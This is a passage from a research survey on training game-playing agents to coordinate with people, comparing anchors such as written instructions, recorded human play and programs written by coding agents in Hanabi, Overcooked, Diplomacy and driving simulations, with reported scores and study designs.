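There appears to be no published replication of the ten-person study, and no later experiment in which people play a game with an agent trained by instructRL. The closest later work, by Srivastava and colleagues (including Sadigh), uses instructRL's learning rule but derives the instruction from the agent's own experience. After the agent trains for a while, a language model writes a rule based on the agent's best and worst games, and the next stage of training pulls the agent toward that rule. The two steps then repeat.

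In Say-Select, the listener trained with ordinary Q-learning for 200 games before it received its first rule, then received a new rule every 500 games. An early rule could be odd, such as choosing ball 4 after hearing 2, 3, 4 or 5. The rules converged on choosing the same number as the partner, and the agents learned this obvious code without instruction from a person. Srivastava and colleagues measured this by comparing the listener's policy with that code, not by having people play the game.

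An agent learned to cross a seven-by-seven maze in which red squares meant "go south" and blue squares meant "go north, then east". Each square where one of those moves was best had a 50% chance of being coloured, and all the others were blank. Fifty university students then had to solve a new maze with the same colour code in as few steps as possible. One group had no help, another saw a picture of the best moves in a different maze, and the third read a rule that an agent had learned in that different maze. The students with the rule needed the fewest steps and found their aid more useful than the students with the picture found theirs.

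The students solved the maze alone, so the experiment tests whether an agent's rule can teach a person, not whether the agent makes a good partner. Like the Hanabi study, it lacks a comparison with a rule from an agent trained without language. It does show that a short text can be useful without describing a whole policy. A language model given only the final rules, without the agent's Q-values, never solved the maze in the time allowed. But the students could combine the rule with their own exploration, much as a Hanabi player combines an instruction with knowledge of the cards.

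Another of their experiments comes closer to joint play. A language model described simple pictures made of coloured shapes, and 20 people tried to rebuild the pictures from its descriptions. They worked faster and more accurately with descriptions that followed a learned rule than with the model's original ones. About 55% preferred the new descriptions. In this experiment, though, the researchers added the rule to the speaker's prompt rather than using it to regularize reinforcement learning.

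Chirra and colleagues tested their agents, which follow written Hanabi conventions, only with bots. The researchers warn that the results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

Larger experiments with people are feasible, however. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), researchers recruited 73 people online to play Overcooked with six kinds of agent. They drew each agent at random from eight training runs so that one unusually good or bad run would not determine the result. Each person received $11 for a session that typically took 34 minutes. The researchers also asked participants about their experience with the game beforehand.

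With 73 participants and the same spread of scores as in Hu and Sadigh's study, the difference between the unexplained instructQ agent and the Q-learning agent would have a standard error of about 1.7 points instead of 4.7. A study of that size could detect a benefit of four or five points for uninformed partners. Detecting a two-point difference reliably would take about 400 people playing one game in each condition, or fewer people playing several games.

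### Other players and other tasks

A single game per agent gives people little time to work out a convention for themselves. Over ten games with the colour agent, an observant player might notice that cards pointed out by colour are usually playable, so having read the instruction would help less. Experienced players might notice this within one game because they already know both styles, but they may also apply a written convention more consistently than beginners. It is therefore unclear whether the instruction would help them more or less than it helps beginners.

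*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) uses a design that, if applied to instructRL, would show whether a written instruction raises the level a team eventually reaches or only helps the team get there sooner. Participants team up with an AI four times in each task and aim for the highest score in the last round. Some see the agent's policy between rounds, while others work with a fixed agent whose policy stays hidden. In another condition, the agent learns from the recent games for five minutes before the next round.

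The instructQ agents do not learn from their human partner, so the person must do all the adapting. A more flexible AI would not necessarily solve this problem. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a communication game using language and images. Pairs of people and pairs of language models both became more accurate and used shorter messages as they developed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. Prompting the models to write more like people shortened their messages to human length, but accuracy and shared vocabulary still lagged. The study tested language models in conversation rather than game agents with a fixed policy, but its result is a reason not to assume that repeated play will produce conventions between a person and an AI.

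A fixed instruction can also be wrong for a particular partner. Srivastava and colleagues paired a Say-Select listener with a speaker who always used the same random code. A listener trained with the usual "same number" instruction eventually learned the code, but more slowly than one without a prior, and the delay grew with the regularization weight. An instructed agent could have the same problem with a person who misread an instruction or preferred another convention, and in a real game it would have no further training to help it adapt.

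Hu and Sadigh wrote the instructions themselves, and no participant chose a convention. A fuller test would let people write their own instructions, train an agent on each, and compare how well each person plays with their own agent and with someone else's. People might write vaguer instructions than the researchers did, or ask for conventions that work badly. They also couldn't revise an instruction between games, because each instructQ agent trains on 32 million games.

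Participants also played only two-player Hanabi, and only with instructQ agents. None played with an instructPPO agent or tried Say-Select. Hanabi suits the method unusually well because players take turns, actions have names, and one sentence can distinguish two common styles of play. In a shared kitchen or a task with a robot, a partner must also anticipate timing and movement, and it may be much harder to write a sentence that predicts those accurately.

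## Using human play instead of language as the anchor

An older kind of anchor uses records of human behavior. Behavioral cloning trains a model to imitate the recorded actions, and the model's predicted probabilities become the prior. This can capture some habits that people find hard to describe. For example, few drivers could say exactly how large a gap they wait for before pulling out, but it can be measured from a traffic log.

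A cloned prior covers far more decisions than an instruction. Hu and Sadigh's colour instruction deals only with the partner's last move and rates every colour hint the same. A clone of human Hanabi play gives a separate probability to each hint, play and discard, based on the whole game so far. It can learn unwritten habits, such as which card people discard when they have no better move, but it also copies their mistakes.

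### From twenty observations to a Diplomacy tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied agents that join a group with a settled convention after seeing only a little of its behaviour. They trained the agents to maximize, in effect,

J(π) + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where J is the self-play reward and the sum runs over the observations, each pairing a situation s with the action a that a group member took there.

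In one game, ten cars crossed a grid, earning a point for each destination reached and losing five for hitting another car. Self-play led to driving on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and a car trained in one convention did badly among cars trained in the other. Twenty observed moves, two from each car, were enough to guide training to the group's side. A policy trained only to imitate those twenty moves drove badly. The cars learned from reward how to reach their destinations, so the observations only had to determine which side to drive on, much as an instruction determines the code in Say-Select.

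Observations could also lead agents to a convention that self-play missed. In another game, two players could collect plants for 1 point or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. No self-play pair learned to hunt the stag, because hunting alone earns nothing and an untrained partner rarely turns up. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt, and scored more than the self-play pairs. The partners in all these tests were trained agents, not people.

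Harder games need many more records, and even then a clone tends to play worse than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a chess model cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999, which plays clearly below their average level in all but the fastest games. A likely reason is that strong players look ahead and the clone does not. When Jacob and colleagues added a search anchored to the clone, the combination predicted 54.3% of these players' moves, compared with 53.2% for the clone alone, and played more strongly.

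Bakhtin and colleagues built their Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, on the same idea but replaced the single λ with a range of values. Its search often uses a high λ for the other players, which keeps their predicted moves close to human habits, and a low λ to choose its own moves. Two versions played in a tournament of 200 anonymous games with 62 people, each game with one bot and six people. They earned the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. An earlier agent trained by self-play alone was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

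### How piKL3 turns recorded games into a partner

In 2022, Hu and colleagues applied human anchors to Hanabi in a three-step method called piKL3. They obtained about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, an online games site, and trained a clone on 235,000 of them without filtering out weak players. The recorded teams averaged 15.88 points. The clone scored 19.72 when it played with a copy of itself and always chose its most probable move, which avoids many rarer blunders.

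The first step produces a better model of strong players. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 new games with piKL's search, anchored to the clone at weights centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. This took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained a network to imitate the players in these games, with the weight as an extra input that sets the skill level. Its self-play score rose from 21.81 at a weight of 10 to 22.66 at a weight of 1.

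In the second step, a new agent learns to play well with this model as its fixed partner, using the update that instructQ later adopted. The pull toward the original clone discourages odd moves that happen to improve the model's play but would puzzle a person. Such moves seem to be a real danger. Hu and colleagues also trained an agent without the pull as a best response to the clone, which means it learned to score as high as possible with that partner. The pair scored 23.19, although the clone scores only 19.72 with itself. They suspect that the agent was exploiting the clone's flaws.

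In the third step, during play, the agent simulates about 5,000 continuations before each move, but it departs from its trained policy only when another move looks much better. The simulations are meant to prevent disastrous moves in positions that training rarely reached.

### Two experiments with people

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers from social media, forums and Hanabi groups. Each tester was to play with three partners in random order: piKL3, the unregularized best response to the clone, and a human expert with more than 500 hours of experience. The platform had no chat, the usernames were random, and the bots paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were bots.

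| Testers | Number | With human experts | With the unregularized best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts as a partner for strangers. Across all testers, its 2.6-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors if the conditions are treated as independent. The evidence is stronger for the 42 non-expert testers, who averaged 16.5 points with piKL3 and 11.7 with human experts, a gap of just over two standard errors. Expert testers did best with other experts, probably because they share a few well-known sets of conventions.

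The experiment does not show that regularization helped. The 0.45-point difference between the two bots amounts to 25 points over 56 games, and the two newcomers account for 20 of them. Without the newcomers, both bots average 17.4.

The second experiment focused on experts, who alternated between the two bots for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points in 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 in 111 games with the unregularized best response (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response (p = 0.058). The p-values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Both kinds of test treat repeated games by the same expert as independent. The results favour piKL3 but are weak evidence, and they don't show which of its three steps helped.

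It is tempting to compare piKL3's 17.18 points with the 18.70 that people scored with instructQ agents after reading the instruction. Both studies counted a lost game as zero, but they differed in other ways that matter:

- The instructQ participants knew their partner's convention, while piKL3's testers knew nothing about theirs.
- Average scores with piKL3 ranged from 10.00 for the two newcomers and 14.47 for beginners to 19.29 for experts, so the mix of skill levels alone could produce a difference of 1.5 points. Hu and Sadigh did not report their participants' experience.
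- Only ten people played with the instructQ agents, and none of them played with a human partner for comparison.

The closer comparison is with the instructQ agent, which scored 7.80 when its human partners had no explanation. That is far below 17.18, which fits the idea that an agent anchored to common habits needs less explaining. But the unknown skill of the ten participants affects this comparison too.

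### Stand-ins for human players

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* uses human proxies instead of live partners. The proxies were first trained to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, where the players in this dataset follow the H-group conventions. They were then improved through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The challenge keeps the proxies private and limits each entrant to 1,000 games with them in the two-player setting, which makes it hard to tune an agent to their quirks.

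The two proxies for two-player games score 22.55 and 22.97 when paired with themselves, three to four points more than their clones. The clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, while the proxies did so in 0.1% or fewer. The designers checked in several ways that the proxies had kept the human conventions. The proxies still predicted 63% of moves in unseen human games, somewhat less than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played. In one game that the designers examined move by move, 88% of the moves followed the conventions.

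None of these checks involved live people. Averages such as the frequency of hints can match even when individual hints mean different things, and good play with a clone mainly shows agreement with the data used to train both. The proxies represent one community of strong players, whose recorded games average 23.09 points. OBL level 4 scores 21.04 with these proxies but 16.76 with the proxy in the original OBL study, so the choice of proxy can matter as much as the choice of method.

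### How strong the pull has to be

The challenge's designers report in an appendix that they trained eight agents from the same clone with different regularization weights. The loss weighted the human penalty by λ and the self-play objective by 1 − λ, so the values of λ are not comparable with instructRL's.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect self-play games | Lost self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|
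| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

All eight agents scored well above the clone's 19.53 in self-play, with the best average, 23.42, at λ = 0.13. But the agents trained at λ = 0 and 0.01 played badly with the clone because they had started from human play and drifted to their own conventions. Strong regularization preserved some of the clone's blunders. The middle of the range gave both better self-play and compatible conventions, so the anchor did not reduce reward there. The agents at λ = 0 may have trained badly with these settings, and regularization may have helped partly by stabilizing learning.

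### What a small dataset is worth

The challenge's public data include 1,858 two-player games, and its designers used 1,000 of them to train their baselines. The leaderboard gives the average scores with the proxies.

| Method | Human data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to the small clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Population training | None | 14.01 | 16 |
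| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play regularized toward the small clone | 1,000 games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| The small clone alone | 1,000 games | 2.12 | 0 |

Regularization beat ordinary self-play by 2.6 points but scored below three methods that use no human data. But a best response to a clone of the full dataset scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other, though it had the advantage of learning from the same games as the proxies.

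Written H-group conventions nearly doubled the score of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason before answering. Its median score was zero, so it lost at least half its games and, with the conventions, must have averaged about 20 points or more in the rest. It played only 100 games, and the designers' published rules prompt, which is for three players, swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives. If the two-player prompt contained the same error, the scores may understate what the model could do.

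An inaccurate anchor can be worse than none because it influences the agent just as strongly where its predictions are wrong. The small clone predicts only 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for a clone of the full dataset. Suppose it rates a bad move 20 times as likely as a good one. Under instructQ's rule with λ = 0.25, the agent then chooses the bad move unless the good move's Q-value is more than about 0.75 points higher. In self-play, the anchor biases both players in the same way, so the partner can learn to expect the bad move, and the pair may develop a convention around it that no person uses.

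Using the small clone as a partner instead of an anchor avoids this pull. The agent has to cope with the clone's mistakes but has no incentive to repeat them. This may explain why the best response scored 19.41 and the regularized agent 12.76, although the two also had different network designs. The best response played less like people, predicting 25% of human moves compared with 40% for the regularized agent. With three players, the regularized agent scored higher, at 14.03 compared with 11.89, so neither way of using a small dataset is always better.

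### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving is a more favourable case. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) combined self-play with human driving records in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, and *SPACeR* (2025) describes self-play anchored to a large model of human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (June 2026) then measured how much human driving data the anchor needs, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

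The researchers trained models to imitate the human drivers of Waymo's test vehicles, using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving data. Simulated cars then learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a KL penalty for deviating from the imitation model's behavior. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. In each of 10,000 new nine-second test scenes, one trained car drove among road users that replayed recorded human movements.

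| Human driving in the anchor | Trips completed safely | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the share of trips completed safely hardly changed because the cars left the road more often. Trips also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, which was closer to the recorded drivers' pace. The clone alone completed only 37% of trips safely, so reward corrected most of its faults.

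A weak anchor can do harm. Compared with using no anchor, the 10-minute anchor lowered the share of safe trips by 2.6 percentage points, nearly three standard errors. At-fault collisions still fell, but other collisions rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Some of these collisions may be artefacts of the test, since a replayed car cannot brake for a vehicle in its way.

In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed road users. With rule-based cars that could react, the rate fell less, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the share of safe trips stayed at 89%. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test the cars with live drivers.

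Thirty minutes of data helped in driving, while 1,000 Hanabi games helped little. The amount of data alone does not explain this, since 30 minutes at ten decisions per second contain about 18,000 decisions and the Hanabi games contain about 65,000. A more likely explanation is that habits of speed and distance show up in almost every moment of driving, while the meaning of a Hanabi hint depends on a particular combination of cards, stacks and earlier hints, and most combinations rarely recur.

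### Choosing between the two anchors

| | Written instruction | Recorded human play |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One instruction and, for Hanabi, 3,852 stored answers | From 30 minutes of driving to 235,000 Hanabi games |
| Situations covered | Only those the instruction mentions | Every decision, but reliable only near recorded situations |
| Control over the convention | The writer chooses it | It follows from whose play the researchers record |
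| Typical errors | Misread conditions and missing rules | Copied mistakes, mixed styles and poor guesses in rare situations |

Recorded play gives researchers the least control when players are divided between conventions. Suppose 70% of players use the colour-based code and 30% the rank-based one, and a clone chooses between them in the same proportions. If it meets a random player who sticks to one code, the chance that the player reads its hint correctly is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Always using the colour code would raise this to 70%, and agreeing on a code beforehand would raise it to 100%. A clone that uses earlier moves can work out its partner's code during the game, but it may lose lives first. Researchers can also select a more uniform group, as the challenge's designers did, if enough of its games exist.

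An instruction suits a partner who can read it and wants a particular convention. Human records suit strangers who will follow their usual habits without discussion. The two could also work together, with the agent choosing the action that maximizes

Q(τ, a) + λ₁ log p_language(a) + λ₂ log p_human(a).

The instruction would favour colour hints over rank hints, and the records of human play would guide the choice of which colour to name and when to discard. The weights would need careful tuning, because a confident clone could outweigh the instruction's limited bonus and restore the convention the instruction was meant to replace.

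## Using a program written by a coding agent as the anchor

A program that plays by written conventions can combine the control of an instruction with the coverage of human records. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write such programs for Hanabi and used them as anchors for reinforcement learning. A coding agent is a language model that can use software to edit files, run code and see the results. Compared with similar neural networks trained without an anchor, the anchored networks scored about 0.2 points less in self-play, about 10 points more with human proxies, and more than 17 points more with a bot that follows the same written conventions.

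### From written conventions to a program

The H-Group, a Hanabi community, agrees on its conventions at the start of each game. Chirra and colleagues used Level 1 of these conventions, which is much richer than the rule "play the cards whose colour I name".

Under Level 1, each hint is mainly about one card, called its focus. Each player has a "chop", the oldest card that no hint has pointed out, which the player usually discards next. If a hint points to the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise the focus is normally the newest card that the hint points out for the first time. The hint means "play this card", either now or after the cards that must come before it, unless the focus is the chop. In that case it can instead mean "save this card", but only if the card is a 2 or a 5 pointed out by rank, or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs.

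Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. Nobody has given Bob a hint yet, and Alice now points out a single 4, the second-oldest card in his hand. That card is not his chop, so the hint means "play". Bob should conclude that he holds the red, green or blue 4, since those are the only 4s that can be played now.

InstructRL's prior could not express these rules, because the chop depends on earlier hints that its prompt leaves out.

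Each coding session starts in a workspace that contains only the rules of the game, the conventions with worked examples, a template for the program and a tool for running test games. The agent has no internet access and cannot see the simulator's code. It has up to two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it, and it must log the reason for each revision.

The agent tries to write a program that scores well with programs written independently from the same conventions. It can measure only self-play during the session, so it has to judge which version would work best with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues ran six sessions per model and reworded the instructions each time, so that agreement between programs could not depend on identical prompts.

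One program, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, records which of the 25 combinations of colour and rank are still possible for each of the ten cards in the two hands. Its records for the partner's cards represent what the partner could have worked out. When a hint could mean "play" or "save", the program keeps both interpretations. If later events rule out an interpretation, it goes back to what the hints literally prove. The finished program runs without the language model.

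### Training a network around the program

The programs follow the conventions but do not play especially well. Those written by GPT-6 Astra average 21.53 points in self-play, about three points below the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that inferences that depend on a long history of play are hard to code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, can learn such inferences from billions of moves.

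They therefore trained recurrent networks by self-play, adding a cross-entropy loss with weight 0.2 to pull the networks toward the program's actions. Training otherwise used IPPO, a version of PPO in which each player learns from its own observations, with the strong reward for randomness studied by Forkel and colleagues. The resulting hybrid policy plays without the program.

| | InstructRL's prior in Hanabi | Code policy |
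|---|---|---|
| Information used | The partner's last move | Everything the player has observed during the game |
| Advice | A yes or no for each of 12 types of action | One exact action |
| Language-model work | 3,852 answers per instruction | A coding session of up to two hours per program |
| Convention | One rule for responding to the last move | A set of rules for hinting, playing, saving and discarding |

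Neither method needs to call a language model during training, but a program can compute its advice for any position, however long the game has lasted.

Chirra and colleagues report results for only one regularization weight, λ = 0.2. Hu and Sadigh lowered their weight almost to zero during training, and the Hanabi networks anchored to human play changed greatly with the weight. A different λ might make the hybrids stronger or make them follow the conventions more closely.

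### What the anchor costs and gains with two players

Chirra and colleagues tested the hybrids with two kinds of unfamiliar partner. The first was a pair of human proxies from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained on games by players who use H-group conventions. The second was the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote. According to its project page, will-hanabi-bot, it is deterministic and meant for games with people. It can handle some weak play but relies on its partners to follow the conventions. Chirra and colleagues set it to Level 1.

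| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with a strong reward for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrids from GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
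| Hybrids from Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Compared with the same optimizer without an anchor (first row), the GPT-6 Astra hybrids lose 0.20 points in self-play, or 0.8% of the maximum score, but gain 10.1 points with the human proxies and 17.6 with the bot. The results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are similar, with a loss of 0.17 points and gains of 9.3 and 17.3.

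Most of the improvement with the bot comes from the conventions themselves. GPT-6 Astra's programs score 15.6 points more with the bot than the unanchored networks, and training the hybrids adds another 2.0. With the human proxies, the programs' advantage is 6.2 points and training adds 3.9.

The hybrids also score more with the bot than the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. This is possible because the hybrid is the stronger player and makes half of the team's moves.

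OBL level 4 is a useful comparison because its training uses no human games or written conventions. It scores within about two points of the hybrids when paired with the human proxies, but nearly 17 points below the hybrids when paired with the bot. The proxies are neural networks that use the whole game history, and the challenge's designers expect them to adjust when a partner's moves don't fit the proxies' conventions. The bot depends more on correct signals. If Alice's hint has the wrong focus, the bot may play a card that doesn't fit. A person who knows the conventions might be more forgiving than the bot, but neither study tested this.

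The advantage over OBL with the human proxies is less certain than the table suggests. On the challenge's own leaderboard, OBL level 4 scores 21.04, only 0.7 points below the best hybrids. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap between this score and OBL's score in the table, because the standard error of 0.16 for four OBL networks implies that single networks typically differ from the average by about 0.3 points. The proxies' scores with themselves also differ, averaging 22.76 on the leaderboard and 23.80 in the study by Chirra and colleagues. The two evaluations may differ in some important way, so comparing agents within one of them is safer than comparing across both.

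Both kinds of partner also fit the conventions that the hybrids learned. The hybrids were not tested with people or with partners who follow different conventions.

### More players and a growing cost

In games with three to five players, the anchor reduces self-play performance more, and its advantage with the bot is smaller. The next table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Players | IPPO self-play | Hybrid self-play | Self-play cost | IPPO with the bot | Program with the bot | Hybrid with the bot |
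|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.38 | 0.28 | 7.18 | 22.72 | 22.91 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.14 | 0.40 | 8.85 | 22.40 | 22.28 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.16 | 0.54 | 11.94 | 20.91 | 20.03 |

The comparison agents in the table, which Chirra and colleagues label only as IPPO, probably had the larger reward for randomness too. Agents from different seeds score almost as well together as with themselves, for example 24.59 points with three players. When Forkel and colleagues used a small reward for randomness, three-player agents from different seeds scored only 3.57 together. If the IPPO agents did have the larger reward, the hybrids don't show whether an anchor alone could make separate runs agree, because that reward already does so.

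In five-player games with the bot, the hybrid scores 0.88 points less than the program, about 3.4 times the standard error of the difference. With a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the score drops by almost as much, from 20.90 to 20.06, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the networks drift away from the convention during self-play. A network gains reward by departing from the program's advice whenever its copies understand the new signal, and the penalty discourages this but does not prevent it. In five-player self-play, the hybrid scores 1.41 points more than the program, and some of that gain may come from signals that the bot misreads. The networks may also copy the five-player convention less accurately, since there are more partners to hint to and more hints to interpret.

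Researchers could distinguish these explanations by finding the moves where the network and program disagree. If the network's choices raise the score with copies of itself but lower it with the bot, the cause is drift. If they lower both scores, the network has failed to learn part of the convention. A larger λ should also reduce drift.

Reward can strengthen a convention as well as weaken it. In three-player games, the H-group uses a move called a finesse. Suppose the red stack is at 1, Bob holds the red 2 without knowing it, and Cara holds the red 3. Alice gives Cara a hint that means "play your red card". Bob sees that Cara's card does not fit yet, concludes that he must hold the red 2, and plays it. Cara then plays her 3, so one hint leads to two plays.

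| Three-player agent | Gave the hint when a finesse was available | Completed the finesse |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no conventions supplied | 0.35% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, conventions supplied | 43% | 32% |
| Hybrids from GPT-6 Astra's programs | 59% | 45% |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 57% | 48% |

Ordinary self-play never produced a finesse, perhaps because the hint wastes a token unless Bob already knows how to respond. The program supplies both the hint and the response to it, and the network then uses the convention more often than the program did. But finesses are too rare to explain much of the score. The kind that Chirra and colleagues counted was available on about 0.4% of turns, or roughly once every four or five games.

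### How much the written conventions add

The coding agents also wrote Hanabi programs without seeing the H-group conventions. Comparing the two sets of programs shows how much the supplied text helps beyond the models' general knowledge.

| Model | Self-play, without → with the text | Human proxies, without → with | Will-Hanabi bot, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 → 18.59 | 15.53 → 16.92 | 7.42 → 18.54 |
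| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 → 20.05 | 18.60 → 17.75 | 12.38 → 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 → 21.53 | 17.02 → 17.87 | 12.09 → 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 → 21.81 | 19.34 → 18.17 | 14.87 → 20.25 |

The text raises the average across the four models from 11.7 to 19.2 with the bot. With the human proxies, the average hardly changes, from 17.6 without the text to 17.7 with it. This is surprising because the proxies learned from people who follow H-group conventions. Level 1 may cover too little of what those people do. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* describes the H-group conventions as a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill, so a strong player uses many signals beyond Level 1.

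Even without the text, the programs score 7 to 15 points with the bot, compared with about 4 to 6 for the neural networks without an anchor. The models' general knowledge about how people play could explain part of this lead. They may also have learned the H-group conventions from their training data.

Chirra and colleagues tested four models on the Level 1 conventions without giving them the documentation. The models knew most of the rules, earning 83 to 89% of the points on 12 questions such as what the chop is, but they often misapplied them, scoring 42 to 75% on 12 worked examples. Programs written "without conventions" therefore come from models that already know many of them, so the comparison probably understates how much a written guide would add for an unfamiliar set of conventions.

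This knowledge differs from the guesses about cats and lamps in the earlier study by Hayler and colleagues. The H-group conventions are documented and people use them, so a model can learn them.

Weaker models had trouble turning the text into working code. The text lowered the self-play score from 16.76 to 11.40 for GPT-5.5's programs and from 13.82 to 1.54 for GPT-5.6 Luna's. A detailed guide gives a model more rules to combine, and one mistaken rule can cause repeated bad plays. A program with such mistakes would also make a poor anchor, since the training loss would pull the network toward them.

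Chirra and colleagues based all their hybrids on programs written with the conventions. A hybrid based on programs written without them would show how much of the gain requires the text. It would probably do worse with the bot but might do just as well with the human proxies, since the two kinds of program already score about the same with them.

### Why earlier programs coordinated poorly

Hayler and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about language-model agents earlier in 2026. Their agents coordinated poorly with strangers even in very small games, and agents that wrote programs seemed to choose arbitrary conventions more often than those that picked each move directly. Shashank Reddy Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both studies.

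In the cat-and-dog game, some programs ordered the animals as cat, dog and the signals as on, off, so the lit lamp stood for the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so the unlit lamp stood for the cat. Each program worked when paired with itself, but pairing the two kinds made Bob guess wrong. Alphabetical order is no more reliable, because cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

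The later study used newer models and let them test and revise their programs instead of writing them in a single step. To separate the effects of these two changes, Chirra and colleagues had three models write programs both ways for ten game settings. In nine of the ten, GPT-6 Astra's single-step programs already had higher cross-play scores between runs than the strongest reinforcement-learning method. Revision improved cross-play in 25 of 30 comparisons across the three models.

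When no conventions were supplied in Hanabi, revision raised GPT-6 Astra's cross-play score only from 18.91 to 19.43, but it raised the score of the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna from 6.98 to 13.19. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better models, and feedback from test games adds to it.

The games also differed in whether players could recover from a misunderstanding. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice sends one signal and Bob makes one guess, so they cannot notice a misunderstanding and correct it. Overcooked V2 lasts for many moves, so players who misunderstand each other lose some points but can still recover. In some of its kitchens, one player sees which dish to make and the other has to cook it, with no ready-made way to communicate. One program written by Claude Fable 5.1 assigns probabilities to 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates them after deliveries.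 Programs written by GPT-6 Astra try another signal if the cook does not react.

Other Overcooked V2 kitchens offer almost the same choice as the cat-and-dog game. One player can press a button that shows the partner the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the simpler of these kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points when paired with themselves and 137 when paired with programs from other runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 149 and 129, which suggests that some avoided the deduction by using private signals instead of the button. This would fit Hayler and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely gave up reward to reveal the animal.

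The goal in the instructions matters too. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to maximise only their self-play score in Overcooked V2. More capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because their skill helped them find private conventions and nothing in the task discouraged this.

Hayler and colleagues had also told their agents to aim for high scores with strangers, but this instruction alone was not enough for the older models. They added a short text of general principles, such as avoiding any signal that an equivalent one could replace. In about half or more of the nine games, the text helped agents that chose each move directly, but it helped the program-writing agents in only two. Their programs changed in response to the text but rarely handled unusual situations correctly, and the agents had no test games to reveal the errors.

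### When a program is enough

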